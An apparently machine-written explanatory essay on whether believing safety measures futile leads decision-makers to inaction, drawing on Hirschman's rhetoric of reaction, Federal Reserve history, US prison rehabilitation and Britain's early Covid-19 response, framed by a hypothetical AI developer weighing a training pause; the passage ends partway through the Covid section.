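# Does believing that safety measures do not work lead decision-makers to do nothing?

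## What does the claim say, and what would show that it is true?

Suppose a company training an advanced AI model finds signs that the model could be dangerous, and its managers consider stopping until they have better safeguards. They expect rivals to carry on anyway, conclude that stopping would not make the world safer, and continue training.

Critics of such a decision might claim that decision-makers who could reduce a danger often do nothing because they wrongly believe that the available measures would fail. The same claim appears in debates about central banks, prisons and public health. An *efficacy belief* is a decision-maker's belief about what a measure would achieve if someone took it. A *futility belief* is an efficacy belief that the measure would achieve nothing, or too little to matter. The managers in the example do not deny the danger. If they did, the denial would be enough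 to explain their inaction, so only people who recognise a danger and still do not act can be evidence for the claim.

The company in the example is a *frontier developer*, one of the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training is the long, expensive computation through which a model acquires its abilities from data. Nobody can fully predict those abilities in advance, so developers test for them during training. Several developers have published a *safety framework*, a set of rules on which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. A framework might require the company to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and set out what must happen if it could. The company writes these rules itself and can change them. A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt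 to training or releasing models. A company that pauses without waiting for the others takes a *unilateral measure*. Several companies can also pause together, by agreement or because a law requires it.

### Four ways to doubt a measure

"It wouldn't work" can mean different things, the simplest being that a safety measure would have no effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, gives the example of background checks for gun buyers, which opponents dismiss by saying they would do no good at all.

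Someone can also accept that a tool works but think its effect is too small. For example, some governments and employers enrol workers in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, two critics whom Sunstein cites, think this does too little for retirement savings and that a legal duty to save would do better.

A different complaint is that the effect, whatever its size, does not justify the measure's drawbacks. Sunstein concedes that some measures change behaviour as intended and still leave people worse off, as when a warning spoils someone's enjoyment of popcorn. This is a futility belief only in a loose sense, since someone who holds it may expect the measure to achieve a lot. It belongs here because people who call an effect "too little to matter" nearly always mean that it is too little to justify the drawbacks.

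Decision-makers may also believe that others will cancel the effect. Sunstein's example is the objection that a single country achieves nothing by cutting its greenhouse gas emissions. The managers in the opening example similarly fear *displacement*, in which others do what a restrained actor gives up, so that the restraint achieves less. Displacement can be partial. If rivals would take up nine tenths of the dangerous work that a company gives up, a tenth of the benefit remains, and whether that tenth justifies a pause again depends on the cost.

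### Hirschman's three arguments against reform

The economist Albert Hirschman drew up the best-known catalogue of such doubts, first in a 1988 lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, and then in a 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. He started from the sociologist T. H. Marshall's account of progress in the West, in which people won civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth and the welfare state in the twentieth. Hirschman noticed that each advance had provoked a backlash, and that opponents kept using the same few arguments.

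The *futility* argument is that an attempted reform makes only superficial changes. The Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto used it against democracy. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* (Shorten, 2015) summarises their view that the vote does not change the division between rulers and ruled. The *perversity* argument is that a reform produces the opposite of what its supporters want. English critics of the Poor Laws, which gave public aid to the destitute, said that the aid encouraged idleness and so created more poverty. The *jeopardy* argument is that a reform, even if it works, endangers something people have already won. Friedrich Hayek, for example, argued that a government with the sole power to provide certain services threatens individual freedom.

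Applied to a pause, the four doubts line up with Hirschman's arguments roughly as follows.

| Belief | What the managers would think | What would count against it | Nearest argument in Hirschman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Extra months would teach researchers nothing that makes the model safer | An earlier halt during which researchers found and fixed faults | Futility |
| Too small an effect | A halt would help a little, far less than the danger calls for | An estimate of how far the risk falls with each month of delay | Futility |
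| Not worth its cost | A halt would help, but the company would lose revenue and its lead | Figures for benefit and cost, and some way to compare them | Jeopardy, loosely |
| Others will cancel it | Rivals would train the same kind of model anyway | Rivals that slowed down when one company did | Futility, or perversity if the rivals are less careful |

The table's entry on careless rivals matters more than its position suggests, because if a cautious company stops and a reckless one takes the lead, the pause has increased the danger. That is a much stronger objection than saying the pause achieved nothing. In *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991), the political theorist John Dunn made the general point that learning an action will have no important consequences is a far weaker reason against it than learning it will do harm. Believing that a measure is futile therefore cannot produce inaction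 by itself. The belief holds people back only when trying the measure requires some sacrifice, and a pause requires a large one.

Hirschman gave equal weight to two claims about the perverse effect, that opponents of reform invoke it constantly and that it occurs far less often than they say. He supported the first with two centuries of quotations, but the second mainly with an argument from plausibility. He thought side effects usually cancel only part of a measure's benefit. Compulsory seat belts, for example, may make a few drivers careless but are unlikely to raise the total number of fatal accidents. He added that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing when a measure backfires. These arguments don't measure how often reforms fail, and the one about noticing applies only to measures that someone has tried.

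Dunn thought that Hirschman had misclassified Edmund Burke, the most famous opponent of the French Revolution. On Dunn's reading, Burke argued chiefly that a democratic rebuilding of the state would destroy existing civil rights. That is an argument from jeopardy rather than perversity, and in the short term Burke was right. Dunn agreed that opponents of the welfare state had badly abused the jeopardy argument, but he thought it applied to modern politics far more widely than the perversity argument. He also remarked that a bias for hope is no more of a merit in judging facts than a bias for despair. So nobody can dismiss a doubt about a safety measure merely because it resembles a familiar argument.

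Shorten objects that Hirschman treats the three arguments as rationalisations, which people produce after the fact to defend an interest they already had. Shorten thinks that speakers may sincerely believe what they say, and may be persuading themselves as much as their audience. This matters for the claim about inaction because a rationalisation that comes after a decision cannot have caused it. Shorten also finds the arguments contradictory because, he says, a reform cannot logically be both ineffectual and a danger to other things. That seems too strong, since a pause could leave the danger unchanged and still make the company lose its lead.

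Hirschman came to think that reformers had matching bad habits. In a later essay in The American Prospect, he wrote that they claim that disaster is so near that one must act whatever the consequences, that history is on their side, and that every reform strengthens every other. Santiago Gerchunoff, who wrote the prologue to *La retórica reaccionaria* (2021), a Spanish edition of Hirschman's book, recounts that Hirschman asked at the last minute to replace "reaction" in the title with "intransigence", and that his American editor refused. According to Gerchunoff, Hirschman was by then troubled by how confidently people on either side used a theory to predict how a change would turn out. Demanding a safety measure because there is no time to ask whether it works is no better justified than rejecting it without asking.

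### What people do when they doubt a measure

Decision-makers who doubt a measure may drop it and take a different one against the same danger, which is called *switching*, rather than do nothing. In 1795, for example, England began to supplement low wages out of public funds. Critics said this encouraged idleness, and they replaced it with a harsher system. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 made the workhouse the only form of public assistance. Inmates had to wear special clothing and live apart from their families, which was meant to deter people from seeking help.

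Experts who lose faith in their own tools often switch to others. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that reminders, labels and similar measures aimed at individuals have had disappointing results and draw support away from changes to laws and institutions. Sunstein sees this as an example of Hirschman's futility and perversity arguments. But Chater and Loewenstein are not recommending inaction, since they want their colleagues to work on the larger changes.

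A frontier developer that doubts a pause has at least these courses open to it:

- Inaction, in which it takes no measure against a danger it recognises. It trains on and changes nothing.
- Delay. It puts off the decision, perhaps until the next round of tests, or until rivals have said what they will do.
- A weaker measure, such as a few extra weeks of testing where a long halt had been under discussion.
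- Handing the problem to someone else, usually a government. This can be evasion. It can also be good sense, since a law can bind the rivals too.
- Switching, for instance to tighter security around the model or to research on controlling it.

A researcher who asks only whether the company paused will count all of these as the same refusal and greatly overestimate inaction. It is also a mistake to count any activity as a response, because a company that asks for regulation, gets none and carries on as before has in the end done nothing about the danger.

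### What the evidence has to establish

The claim that a mistaken futility belief caused someone's inaction has three parts, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The decision-maker must have held the belief before deciding. Minutes, internal memos and private messages from the time can show this. A speech given afterwards is much weaker evidence, because people who decided for other reasons can later give more respectable ones. The US Federal Reserve is the best-documented case largely because its officials left such records. AI developers rarely publish theirs, so outsiders studying real decisions about AI safety must rely heavily on public statements.

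The belief must also have changed the decision. Sunstein points to desirability bias, the tendency to believe more readily what one would like to be true. A company that stands to earn billions from its next model has a strong motive to believe that pauses are futile, and might have gone ahead whatever it believed. The belief changed the decision if the managers would have paused had they expected their rivals to stop as well. No record shows this directly, but researchers can look for evidence by comparing companies with similar incentives and different beliefs, or by studying a company whose belief changed while its incentives stayed the same. In an experiment, they can alter the belief and see whether the choice changes too.

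Finally, the belief must have been mistaken, meaning either that it was false or that the evidence at the time did not support it. Managers who had good reason to expect that rivals would carry on, but turned out to be wrong, held a false belief without reasoning badly. If they turned out to be right, their belief may well have caused the inaction, but it was not mistaken.

Historical cases often satisfy part of this test and fail the rest. Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, in 1936 to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, both conservative and radical, it only led landowners to evict their tenants. Hirschman reviewed the historical record and concluded that critics had defamed the law, which had achieved several useful things. If he was right, the belief that the law had failed was false, but his account does not show that anyone gave up a later reform because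 of that belief. In the case of the Poor Law of 1834, critics had stated their belief before the reform, and the design of the workhouse closely reflected it, so the belief probably did shape the decision. But the decision was to switch to a different measure rather than do nothing.

A list of things that could go wrong does not settle whether a doubt is sound. When American reformers proposed to take child support directly from absent fathers' wages, a memorandum circulated that tried to list every way the plan might misfire. Fathers might press for abortions, work off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman wrote in The American Prospect that imagining such reactions reveals very little about how often they would occur, and he warned reformers against being "paralyzed by imaginary fears".

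Trials are better evidence, and they rarely support a single verdict on a whole class of measures. Sunstein reviews research on nudges, which are measures such as reminders, labels and default settings that steer people while leaving them free to choose. Changing a default sometimes has a very large effect, and reminders often have a modest one. Other nudges have no measurable effect, and a few backfire. Bubb and Pildes argue that automatic pension enrolment can backfire, because with a default contribution of 3 percent, more workers join but total savings may still fall. So "nudges do not work" is true only of particular nudges. A general belief that AI safety measures do not work would also have to be tested measure by measure.

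Sunstein's remedy is more testing, which works well for reminders and labels because researchers can send a reminder to half of a large group and compare the two halves. Testing works much less well for doubts about how rivals would respond to a pause, because there are only a few frontier developers, and as long as none of them pauses, nobody can observe what the others would do.

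## What happened when the US Federal Reserve doubted its own tools?

No rival can undo the US Federal Reserve's work by issuing its own dollars, so Fed officials could test their doubts about their tools by acting. The Fed influences how much commercial banks can lend and what borrowers pay in interest. When it buys government bonds, it pays with newly created money, which makes credit cheaper and encourages spending, so unemployment tends to fall and prices tend to rise. When it raises interest rates, spending slows and inflation eventually comes down, usually after some people have lost their jobs.

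In *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History*, Romer and Romer (2012) argue that Fed officials have done more damage by underrating monetary policy than by overrating it. They cite the Great Depression of the 1930s, the high inflation of the 1970s and the slow recovery after the recession of 2007–09. Hardly any official in these periods thought that monetary policy never works. In the version published in the American Economic Review, Romer and Romer (2013) describe the recurring belief as being that policy has little impact "under the prevailing circumstances". This belief is harder to change than a general one, because someone who holds it can accept every past success and still say that things are different now.

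### Cheap money in a collapsing economy

Between 1929 and 1933 the US money stock fell by 26 percent, prices by 25 percent and output by 27 percent. The Fed consisted of twelve regional Reserve Banks and a Board in Washington, none of which could easily commit the others to a policy. In the summer of 1930 the Reserve Bank of New York proposed expanding the supply of money and credit. Most of the other Reserve Banks objected, and the Fed did little.

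According to Romer and Romer, the objectors concluded that credit was already as easy as it could usefully be, because interest rates were low, banks held more reserves than the law required and so seemed to have money to spare, and banks were borrowing little from the Fed. One objector wrote of the "fruitlessness and unwisdom" of pushing rates lower still. The objectors also believed that the slump was the result of the excesses of the 1920s, which cheap money could not put right.

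All of these indicators misled them. The real cost of a loan depends on what happens to prices before the borrower repays it. Prices fell by about 7 percent a year over the slump, so a firm that borrowed at 4 percent paid a real rate of more than 11 percent, because the dollars it repaid bought more than the dollars it had borrowed. Nobody in 1930 could know how far prices would fall, but a low interest rate while prices were falling was poor evidence of easy credit.

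The fall in banks' borrowing from the Fed was misleading. *Alternative Policies* (Friedman and Schwartz, 1965) reports that the Fed's direct loans to banks fell from $590 million in December 1929 to $200 million in October 1930, which looked like a sign that banks had all the money they wanted. But when a bank repays the Fed, that money leaves the banking system, and over the same months the Fed added only $150 million to its holdings of government bonds. While officials thought they had done all they could, the total credit the Fed supplied shrank by $490 million and the money stock fell by 2 percent.

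Friedman and Schwartz found that banks in 1930 were fully using their reserves and would probably have used any more they received. Banks did hold large idle reserves later in the decade, but this does not prove that they had more than they wanted, because a banker who has watched other banks fail may keep idle money as protection.

Friedman and Schwartz also estimated what a bolder policy would have done. They supposed that the Fed had raised its bond holdings by $1 billion in the first ten months of 1930 instead of $150 million, and that banks had used part of the proceeds to repay their loans. The money stock would then have risen by 7 percent instead of falling by 2 percent. They acknowledged that banks and depositors might have behaved differently, but thought that even large allowances for this would hardly change the conclusion. They claimed only that the purchases would have made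 the banking crisis of autumn 1930 smaller, not that they would have prevented it.

The Fed did try large purchases in 1932, largely under pressure from Congress, as Friedman and Schwartz report in *Development of Monetary Policy* (1965). It bought about $1 billion of bonds, then gave up in the summer. George Harrison, who headed the New York Reserve Bank and helped design the programme, explained why to his directors. In May he told them that if banks did not use the credit, "that is another problem". By the end of June he wanted to hold off until banks and businesses were more likely to respond. In July he said that buying bonds merely to make up for the cash that people were hoarding was an "impossible task". The purchases had halted the fall in the money stock, but Harrison was disappointed because he was looking for a revival of confidence and lending.

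Historians disagree about whether these doubts were the real reason. *Monetary Policy, Loan Liquidation, and Industrial Conflict* (1984) argues that the Fed dropped the programme to protect bank profits. Others argue that the Fed feared losing gold. The US had promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price, and too much new money might have led foreigners to doubt that promise and withdraw their gold. In *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?* (2001), Hsieh and Romer found little sign of this fear in the financial press or the Fed's records for 1932. They blame a flawed model of what monetary policy does, together with conflict among the Reserve Banks. *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?* (1999) also concludes that the Fed was free to act, because US gold reserves were so large. The gold explanation looks weak for 1932. The bank-profits explanation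 is harder to rule out, because a banker who loses income when interest rates fall has a motive to believe that low rates do no good.

Romer and Romer accept that the wish to defend the gold standard, as well as pessimism, influenced policy in the 1930s. Many officials also thought that their job was to meet businesses' demand for credit rather than to steady the economy, and divided authority made doing nothing the easiest course.

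The Fed still doubted its tools after the slump ended. In 1935 Marriner Eccles, who led the Fed's Board, told Congress that one "cannot push a string", meaning that a central bank can restrain borrowing but cannot force it. In December 1937, during a new recession, the Federal Open Market Committee, which decides on bond purchases, concluded that effective action would have to come from outside monetary policy. The Fed's one major initiative in these years was to tighten policy. In 1936–37 it doubled the share of deposits that banks had to keep in reserve, because it feared that their idle money would feed an "injurious credit expansion".

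### How overconfidence turned into pessimism

In the 1960s American officials made the opposite mistake. Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, traced it through the Fed's minutes and the annual reports of the president's economic advisers. In 1962 the advisers called 4 percent a "reasonable and prudent" target for unemployment. Later in the decade they came to believe that the country could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting somewhat higher inflation. The government and the Fed stimulated spending, and inflation rose.

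Most economists now think that accepting higher inflation cannot permanently lower unemployment. If policy holds unemployment below a certain level, the *natural rate*, inflation keeps rising, and it falls only when unemployment is above that level. President Nixon's advisers had adopted this view by 1970, but they put the natural rate at 3.8 percent, which was much too low. They therefore calculated that a mild slowdown, with output about 2 percent below the economy's potential for three years, would be enough to lower inflation by about 3 percentage points.

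Inflation did not fall during the mild recession of 1969–70. Arthur Burns, who became the Fed's chairman in February 1970, concluded that inflation had stopped responding to unemployment. Another possible explanation was that the natural rate of unemployment was higher than officials had assumed, so the recession had put little pressure on prices. In May 1971 a staff economist told the committee that inflation seemed to have a floor at about 4 percent, and in June Burns told it that even much higher unemployment would not appreciably moderate the pressure from wages. The economist Giorgio Primiceri later showed that someone learning from the data of the time could plausibly have reached Burns's conclusion. But officials had expected too much from a small amount of slack, and when it did not lower inflation, they lost faith that more slack would.

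Burns wanted an incomes policy, meaning government measures to hold down wages and prices, and complained that the administration had been much too slow to see the need for one. He was turning to a different remedy, but one that relied on others to act, since the Fed had no power to set wages. Romer and Romer describe the result as inaction, which if anything understates it, because the Fed was still encouraging people to spend while Burns waited for the government to restrain prices.

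By the mid-1970s Burns held a more conventional view. He testified in 1974 that the country would have to rely mainly on managing total spending to get back to stable prices. The Fed tightened, and inflation fell substantially after the recession of 1973–75. Policy changed along with Burns's belief while he held the same job, which is some of the better evidence that the belief mattered. It is not conclusive, because inflation had also become more urgent. Burns also led a rapid monetary expansion in 1977, and Romer (2005) admits in *Commentary* that the minutes give remarkably little justification for it.

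The pessimism returned under William Miller, who succeeded Burns in March 1978. Miller testified that three years of high unemployment had been costly and had still left the country with a serious inflation problem. At his first committee meeting, he warned that unless the administration took more believable steps, the fight against inflation would be "left to the Federal Reserve", which he thought would be bad news. At his last meeting, in July 1979, the staff predicted that rising unemployment would do little to reduce inflation.

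Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Fed, instead argues that officials held back because they felt bound to support the government's spending and its wish for low unemployment. In a 1979 lecture, after he had left office, Burns suggested that the Fed could have stopped inflation but that politics had prevented it. Romer suspects Burns of rewriting his own history, since the minutes of the early 1970s contain no sign of a conflict between what he wanted and what he advocated.

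She also checked the Fed's confidential staff forecasts. The staff underpredicted inflation just two quarters ahead by 1.2 percentage points on average, and in the early Burns years they often missed by 4 points or more. Officials who knowingly let inflation rise for political reasons should have seen it coming, so these errors are strong evidence that the Fed did not understand what it was doing. They are weaker evidence that officials thought tightening was useless, because forecasters can misjudge inflation without believing that interest rates are powerless. The minutes are better evidence that officials held that belief.

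As Romer grants, Meltzer's explanation fits the late 1960s. William McChesney Martin, the Fed's chairman from 1951 to 1970, regarded inflation as a grave threat and believed that the Fed could control it. Under him, the Fed had repeatedly responded to rising inflation in the 1950s with serious tightening. He still held those views in the second half of the 1960s, but he let inflation rise, largely because he deferred to the White House and did not want to press his own opinion when so many around him disagreed.

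Paul Volcker, who replaced Miller in August 1979, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he saw no substitute for "monetary discipline". To measure how much the change of outlook mattered, Romer and Romer in 2002 estimated a rule describing how the Fed set interest rates after 1979, then applied it to the preceding decades. The rule implies that Volcker or his successor Alan Greenspan, faced with the inflation of the late 1960s and the 1970s, would have set inflation-adjusted interest rates nearly 4 percentage points higher than Burns and Miller did. Martin's rates in the 1950s were on average close to what the rule implies.

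Inflation, which had approached 10 percent, fell under Volcker, but unemployment reached about 10 percent in the autumn of 1982. Burns and Miller had correctly expected that lowering inflation would hurt the economy, though they were wrong to think that inflation would hardly respond to monetary policy.

### Milder doubts after 2008

After the financial crisis, the Fed's short-term interest rate was almost zero and could go no lower, so it turned to newer tools, chiefly large-scale bond purchases (quantitative easing) and public guidance about how long rates would stay low. Romer and Romer do not blame pessimism for the crisis itself. Before it, officials had apparently been too confident that they could offset a large fall in house prices, and during it they acted aggressively and inventively. Officials came to doubt their tools afterwards, when unemployment stayed high and inflation stayed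 low.

The doubts were strongest among some regional Reserve Bank heads. Richard Fisher of Dallas asked why the Fed should provide billions more when so much money was already "lying fallow", which is close to what the objectors had argued in 1930. Charles Plosser of Philadelphia thought that many of the unemployed needed new trades. He said that a carpenter cannot easily become a nurse, and that monetary policy cannot retrain people. Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City called the benefits of bond purchases small and warned of new bubbles and damage to the Fed's independence.

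The Fed's leaders were more hopeful. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, expected the new tools to give meaningful help, but said monetary policy was "not a panacea". In August 2012 he listed four possible risks. Purchases might disturb the securities markets, reduce confidence in the Fed's ability to withdraw smoothly later, threaten financial stability, or lose the Fed money. He judged these risks manageable, but said the Fed had set a high hurdle for using such tools. Janet Yellen, his deputy, said in April 2012 that the measures so far had not entirely made up for the Fed's inability to cut rates below zero. The Fed therefore responded to these doubts with a weaker measure than it might have taken, but it did act, and Romer and Romer acknowledge the difference.

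In September 2012 the Fed announced that it would keep using its tools until the outlook for jobs improved substantially. Romer and Romer compared officials' forecasts from that month with those from November 2011, when the Fed had taken no substantial new action. The 2012 forecasts showed considerably lower unemployment, falling at a similar rate, and a similar path for inflation. Since the outlook was no worse, it probably wasn't the reason for the bolder policy, and Romer and Romer suggest that officials had come to think better of their tools. This evidence is indirect, and officials might also have lost patience after another year of high unemployment. Romer and Romer say that nobody may ever know whether the earlier caution was unwarranted.

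### Weak and also costly

In all these periods, officials nearly always said that the tool was weak and that using it would do harm. This fits the point that doubt about a measure holds people back only when trying it requires a sacrifice. The objectors of 1930 thought that New York's plan would fail, and they feared that a failure would damage the Fed's credibility and leave it weaker when it needed its resources later. They also expected cheap money to set off new speculation, and one compared it to a stimulant followed by a headache.

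In the 1930s, officials complained both that extra reserves would not revive business and that they could cause inflation in a depressed economy. Both could be true if new money raised prices without raising output, but that is hard to believe when a large share of workers and factories are idle.

In the 1970s the complaints amounted to a single belief, that inflation responds only slightly to unemployment. Burns and his colleagues agreed in principle that tight enough policy, kept up for long enough, would bring inflation down. But the weaker they thought its effect was, the more unemployment they expected it to take, until they considered using it neither desirable nor politically possible. Telling Burns that high interest rates "work" would have told him nothing new, because he needed to know how much unemployment they would require.

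It is therefore hard to say how much of the Fed's passivity came from doubt that its tools would work and how much from fear of their downsides. Romer and Romer also claim more broadly that pessimism has done more harm than overconfidence, but they chose periods in which the economy did badly and then looked for what officials had believed. They did not count the times the Fed doubted a tool, held back and was right to do so, which a history of failures would mostly leave out. The size of the Depression makes their ranking of the errors plausible, but the three periods can't show how often doubt leads a central bank to make mistakes.

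### A former vice chairman replies

Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman from 2006 to 2010 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2018), discussed the paper at the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2013. The Brookings Institution published his remarks as *Comments on “The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History”* (2013). Kohn agreed that officials had misjudged the benefits and drawbacks of acting in the 1930s and the 1970s. He disagreed about the recent years, which meant defending his former colleagues and, for the early part of that period, himself.

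Kohn thought that officials had good reason to be humble. He checked the forecasts that the committee's members had made in June 2010, the last to which he had contributed, and found that all the key relationships had been wrong. Growth had been much slower than they expected, although policy had been more expansionary. Yet unemployment was only a little higher than forecast, and inflation was significantly higher. The Fed was also using tools with almost no history by which to judge their effects.

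He did not think this justified inaction, and he proposed two techniques for acting under such uncertainty. In one, which he calls risk management, officials ask which mistake would hurt the public most if they were too cautious, and take some chances to avoid it. In the 1930s that meant an extra effort against unemployment, and in the 1970s against inflation. In 2012 the priority was again unemployment, partly because the Fed knew how to bring inflation back down if it rose too far. The technique is attractive because it does not require confidence in the tool. An official who thinks bond purchases will probably achieve little can still favour them if wrongly doing nothing would cause much more harm than wrongly buying.

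The other technique is for officials to change policy in steps, watch what happens, update their view of the benefits and drawbacks, and explain to the public how they are deciding. Kohn saw the Fed's record after 2008 as an example. Opponents of bond purchases had often warned of inflation, but as the Fed bought more, inflation and people's expectations of it hardly moved. Officials therefore became willing to go further even when their forecasts had changed little. This accounts for the same shift that Romer and Romer noticed in September 2012. Both sides think beliefs about the tools altered policy, but they disagree about whether the earlier caution was a mistake or a reasonable part of learning how the tools worked.

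Kohn also defended the phrase "no panacea". Low interest rates work partly by persuading people to buy and invest sooner, and the more purchases and investments the Fed has already brought forward, the fewer good ones remain. The risks may also grow, since a larger stock of bonds is harder to sell without upsetting markets. Even if monetary policy could restore full employment by itself, help from other government policies would make the recovery faster and more certain. An official who calls monetary policy "no panacea" may therefore be right. Kohn also noted that his colleagues' concerns had not stopped them from taking bolder steps.

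Volcker's example offers some support to each side. Romer and Romer present him as a chairman who had more faith in monetary policy than his predecessors. Kohn says Volcker did not think anyone knew much about how inflation worked, and largely ignored the staff's forecasts because they had been so poor. But he did know that inflation was very costly and that monetary policy could reduce it, though he could not predict how much harm that would do. He eased policy in the autumn of 1982, with inflation still above his goal, because the recession was deepening and threatening the financial system. This approach is close to Kohn's risk management.

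The episode gives less support to Kohn's case for gradual steps. Kohn himself notes that Volcker acted after gradual policy and nonmonetary measures had failed for years to control inflation. If a tool works only when used forcefully or for a long time, decision-makers who take small steps can wrongly conclude that it doesn't work, which is roughly what happened to Burns after 1970.

Judging by later research, Plosser and Hoenig probably underestimated bond purchases. In a 2020 lecture, *The New Tools of Monetary Policy*, Bernanke reviewed the evidence and concluded that purchases and guidance together could, in normal conditions, do about as much as cutting short-term interest rates by a further 3 percentage points. His conclusion deserves some caution because he had run the programme, and much of the research deserves caution too. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková, Kempf and colleagues,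 2021) found that central banks' own researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did. It is therefore unclear how much faster unemployment would have fallen if the Fed had bought more in 2010 and 2011, because estimates of the effects differ.

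## Has the same thing happened in criminal justice and public health?

Legislators and health officials have acted on doubts about prison and health measures before anyone had tested them properly, even though these measures are easier to study than monetary policy. Researchers can run trials of job training for inmates or check whether patients take their pills, but they cannot rerun 1930 to see what a bolder Federal Reserve would have achieved.

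### Prison rehabilitation in the United States

Reforming offenders was the main aim of American prisons for the first seven decades of the twentieth century, as Cullen and Gendreau recount in *Assessing Correctional Rehabilitation*. A judge might sentence someone to one to ten years, and a parole board would release the prisoner when it thought he had changed. This system made sense only if prisons could change people and parole boards could tell when they had changed.

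In 1966 a committee set up by New York's governor wanted to convert the state's prisons to rehabilitation and needed to know which methods worked best, so it hired the sociologist Robert Martinson and several colleagues. They searched for evaluations of rehabilitation programmes published in English between 1945 and 1967 and kept 231 that met ordinary research standards, such as having an untreated comparison group. Martinson summarised the results in a 1974 magazine article, "What Works?", writing that, "with few and isolated exceptions", the programmes had had no appreciable effect on recidivism, the rate at which offenders return to crime. A year later *Prison Reform* (Ryan, 1975), a White House memorandum, described the findings to President Ford's domestic policy adviser, with the article attached.

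Martinson was good at spotting false successes. A course in using IBM equipment seemed to cut reoffending within a year from 66 percent to 48 percent, but only among young men who finished it. The difference disappeared when Martinson counted everyone who had enrolled, presumably because people who finish a course are also more likely to stay out of trouble. In a California project, young offenders on probation received specially chosen treatment from officers with small caseloads, and fewer of them failed probation than in a comparison group. Martinson and his colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these youths had committed more offences than the comparison group, but their officers had been slower to send them back to custody.

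The failures were often just as hard to interpret. At the Children's Village in Dobbs Ferry, New York, boys received careers guidance, paid work and help with finding a job, but reoffended as often as other boys. However, the school's education staff openly disapproved of the programme, and local businesses would not hire the boys. Martinson conceded that nobody could tell whether the training had failed or had never had a fair chance. Near the end of the article, he applied the same caution to the whole field, saying that some programmes might be working but the research was too bad to detect it. Ryan's summary mentioned that the programmes might not be good enough yet, but not that the studies might be too poor to tell. Unless her superior also read the attachment, all he learned about the data was that they were the best available.

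By 1970 New York State had committed itself to new rehabilitation programmes, and it refused to publish the study or to let Martinson publish it. The study became public only because a lawyer subpoenaed it for a court case. The state's officials had a motive to believe that their measures worked, so governments do not always find it convenient to think that nothing can be done.

Elsewhere the article spread fast. The American Prospect's *Getting Prisons Straight* (1990) calls it arguably the most influential piece its magazine, The Public Interest, ever published. People shortened its message to "nothing works". In 1976 California replaced most of its open-ended sentences with fixed ones and declared in the statute that the purpose of imprisonment was punishment. In 1984 Congress abolished parole for future federal prisoners and instructed judges not to treat prison as a means of rehabilitation.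 The Senate committee behind the bill had reported that almost everyone in criminal justice now doubted that prisons could reliably reform people. In 1986 Congress added long mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences. The number of people in American prisons more than doubled between 1980 and 1990.

Legislators had switched measures, and Martinson's results did little to justify the new one. He had suggested something close to the opposite, writing that if the state could not do more for offenders, "at least we can safely do less". He had in mind releasing low-risk offenders and keeping the rest in prisons that made no attempt to treat them. He added that more offenders at large might mean more crime in total, and that researchers knew almost nothing about how well punishment deterred people. Legislators therefore replaced a measure that had produced disappointing results with one whose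 effects had hardly been studied. In 2014, the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and concluded that making long sentences even longer deters crime only modestly, if at all.

Legislators might have changed the sentencing laws without Martinson. According to the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Historical Background*, rising crime and crowded prisons had already disillusioned the public and many professionals, and Martinson amplified the reaction. Cullen and Gendreau point to the wider upheavals in American society in the early 1970s. Critics on the left thought parole boards were arbitrary and unjust, while conservatives thought they were too lenient. Either group could cite "nothing works" to support a view it already held.

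The criminologist Ted Palmer, who had worked on the California project, replied in 1975 by re-examining 82 of the studies that Martinson had discussed. He counted 39 with positive or partly positive results. The two men were asking partly different questions, because Palmer wanted to know whether some programmes helped some offenders, whereas Martinson had looked for a method that worked reliably. In 1979, a National Academy of Sciences panel judged that Martinson and his colleagues had read the research fairly. But it also thought that many programmes had been too feeble, and many studies too weak, for anyone to conclude that rehabilitation was impossible.

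Martinson withdrew his conclusion that same year in *New Findings, New Views* (1979). After reviewing more research, he thought that some programmes appreciably reduced reoffending, that others did harm, and that much depended on the conditions in which prisons ran them. He warned against the sentencing reforms then gaining support. He now included many studies without a proper comparison group, which he had previously excluded, so his revision did not rest on stricter evidence. It also had far less influence than his original conclusion.

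*Adult Correctional Treatment* (1998) referred to a growing number of social scientists who had moved beyond "nothing works" and were trying to identify what made treatment succeed. In 1995 the psychologist Friedrich Lösel had compared thirteen statistical summaries of the research, and his average corresponds to reoffending rates of roughly 45 percent with treatment and 55 percent without it. This may overstate the benefit. In 2021 Gabrielle Beaudry and colleagues pooled 29 randomised trials of psychological treatment in prison and found a similar benefit, but when they excluded the smallest trials it shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Logan, Wright and Meyers (2025) still argue that rehabilitation mostly fails. "Nothing works" was too strong a claim even for the evidence of 1974, but it was reasonable then, and still is, to expect little from the average prison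 programme.

### Britain in March 2020

British officials deciding how to respond to Covid-19 doubted that they could do more than slow the virus. They also thought that people would tire of restrictions and, if the government imposed them too early, would stop following them just as infections peaked.

The first had a long history. In 2011 Britain's health departments wrote in their plan for pandemic influenza that halting the spread of a new influenza virus would be impossible and that trying to would waste resources. Covid-19 usually takes longer than influenza to pass from one person to the next, which leaves more time to interrupt it, and by early March 2020 China had brought a large outbreak under control. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government, knew about China's success but thought it would not last. On 13 March its members agreed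 unanimously that complete suppression would lead to a second peak once a country relaxed its measures. They were right in a narrow sense, as Britain's second wave showed, but a delay was still very valuable if hospitals could use it to prepare and scientists could use it to develop vaccines and treatments.

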